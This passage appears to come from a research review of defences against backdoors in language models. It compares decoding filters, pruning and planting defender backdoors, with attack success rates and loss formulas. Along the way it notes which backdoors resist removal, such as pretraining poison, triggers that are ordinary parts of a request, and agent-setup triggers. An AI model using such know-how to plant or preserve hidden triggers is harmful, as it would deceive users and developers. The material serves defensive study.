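Only CleanGen had a clear effect on jailbreaks. The GPT-4 judge was poor at recognising prompts with refusal triggers. Some of the successes against refusals also seem to have come with worse output. Pruning raised the model's perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9, a substantial loss of quality. The decoding search selected a temperature of 3.0 for refusals. Models usually write incoherently at that temperature, so the model may have failed to produce a proper refusal for that reason.

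Li and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove than jailbreak backdoors because refusals are all much alike, whereas jailbroken answers vary with the request. The backdoor of Hu and colleagues also has a fixed output, a malicious command, but it survived clean SFT on about 144,000 examples, while 100 examples more than halved the ASR of the refusal backdoors. The experiments differ in too many respects to attribute the difference to pretraining, but they show that a fixed output is not enough to make a backdoor easy to remove.

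CleanGen may be the most promising of the seven for pretraining backdoors. It compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a second model assign to each token, and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability. No clean model should give the attacker's web address a high probability, so the address ought to stand out whatever the trigger was. The second model need not be a clean version of the first, but it must be free of the same poison. Another model trained on the same web pages might have learned the same backdoor, so a model trained on data collected before the attack would be safer. CleanGen only changes the model's output, so the backdoor would remain in the weights.

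### Pruning and where backdoors are stored

Pruning deletes weights or whole components from a model. It does not require a known objective, but it works as a defence only if the backdoor depends on parts of the network that the model can otherwise do without.

Hughes and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Pretraining on varied text spreads general abilities across many overlapping parts of the network, so losing some of those parts does limited damage. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of poisoned examples may create a small, separate circuit. They tested the idea by deleting attention heads, feed-forward layers or individual weights, and measured general ability with MMLU.

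For backdoors that switch off refusals, deleting half the attention heads reduced the average ASR from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half the feed-forward layers reduced it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score. For sentiment backdoors, the same kinds of pruning reduced the ASR from 46% to about 26% and MMLU from 58% to about 44%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal backdoors are less widely distributed in the model than general ability, as hypothesised, but that sentiment backdoors seem to be at least as widely distributed.

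The contrast between the falls in MMLU accuracy and ASR is smaller after accounting for chance. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU's four-choice questions, so a fall from 58% to 44% removes about 42% of the score above chance. By comparison, ASR fell by 52–67% for the refusal backdoors and by 43% for the sentiment backdoors. The refusal backdoors were also weak to begin with, and a damaged model may fail to write a harmful answer even if its backdoor still works.

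When Hughes and colleagues pruned 90% of the network, the attack success rate of the sentiment backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. They say the backdoor persisted or even grew stronger. It could also be that the judge, another language model, labelled broken text as negative. Comparing the rate with and without the trigger would distinguish the two explanations.

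Pruning has brought only modest gains in older models as well. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT. The simplest one ranks heads by how strongly the loss on clean data depends on them:

$$I_h^{l} = \sum_{\text{batches}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{h,\text{key}}^{l}} \right\rVert_2,$$

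where $W_{h,\text{key}}^{l}$ is one of the weight matrices of head $h$ in layer $l$. The method removes the heads with the lowest scores until accuracy on clean data falls below 85%, and then fine-tunes what is left.

Against a trigger based on sentence structure, pruning lowered the share of negative reviews that the model labelled positive from 41.7% to 31.7%. The share was 33.4% after fine-tuning on clean data at a higher learning rate, without pruning. Against a trigger based on writing style, the share was 28.1% with the best pruning method and 28.2% with the higher learning rate. Chapagain and colleagues list pretraining among the stages at which an attacker could strike, but they poisoned the film-review data used for the classification task.

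If narrow training makes a backdoor local, pretraining should produce less local ones. The model learns the backdoor alongside everything else, from documents scattered among billions of ordinary tokens, and can build it from features it also uses for other purposes. This is especially likely with declaration poison, which presents the rule as one technical fact among many, so a model might store it as it stores other facts. Deleting the backdoor would then also delete unrelated knowledge.

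A model may, however, store a rare-trigger backdoor in a few weights regardless of when it learned it, because a rule that connects one strange string to one output has little in common with anything else in the corpus. The amount of training on the rule may affect where the model stores it more than the stage of training does. The sentiment backdoors show that narrow fine-tuning does not guarantee a local circuit, so a developer cannot infer where a backdoor is stored from how the model learned it.

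### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Another approach is to make the hidden backdoor easier to reach by adding new ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, first train the suspect model on two triggers of their own, both of which produce the same harmless sentence. While doing so, they pull the two triggers together in the model's final layer with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j \rVert^2.$$

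Here $I_k$ is the set of prompts containing trigger $k$, $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the final-layer vector for prompt $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$ is the average vector for trigger $j$. Minimising this expression brings the vector for every triggered prompt close to both averages.

Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger often moved into the same region, although they had never trained on that trigger. In one Qwen model, the attacker's trigger originally made answers begin with "Aha". They argue that the new backdoors overwrite this response, so the attacker's trigger now produces the defender's sentence. In the second stage, they train the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear, which should also repair its response to the attacker's trigger.

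The method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning from above 94% to 5.9% in Mistral-7B, 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy on clean data barely changed. Ordinary clean fine-tuning left the ASR at 41%, 90% and 90% respectively. The method also reduced the ASR to between 0% and about 8% for backdoors planted by preference training or by editing weights directly.

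Some evidence suggests that the backdoors merge. Lin and colleagues disabled single attention heads in the layers that mattered most for the attacker's trigger. This lowered the trigger's ASR by 40% on average before they added the new backdoors, and by 94% afterwards. The most important layer for the trigger also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were concentrated.

The main weakness is that the defender's clean data came from the same kind of task as the attacker's poison. In the fine-tuning experiments, both used SST-2 film reviews. The defender did not need to know the trigger or the bad response, but did train the model on the task in which the backdoor appeared. An attacker who poisons web data could plant a backdoor that is active only when an agent sets up software, and correcting the model's answers to film reviews might not remove it.

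The second stage may also work for a simpler reason than merging, because it teaches the model to ignore strange strings and answer as usual. This could help against a rare trigger from pretraining, such as a run of punctuation marks, but the model can't ignore the file-path trigger because it is an ordinary part of the request.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor most reliably removed another when the two behaved similarly. They did not first pull the backdoors together, which may explain why Lin and colleagues had more success. But if the same holds for planted backdoors, the defender would have to plant ones that resemble the attacker's, which would again require a good guess at the objective.
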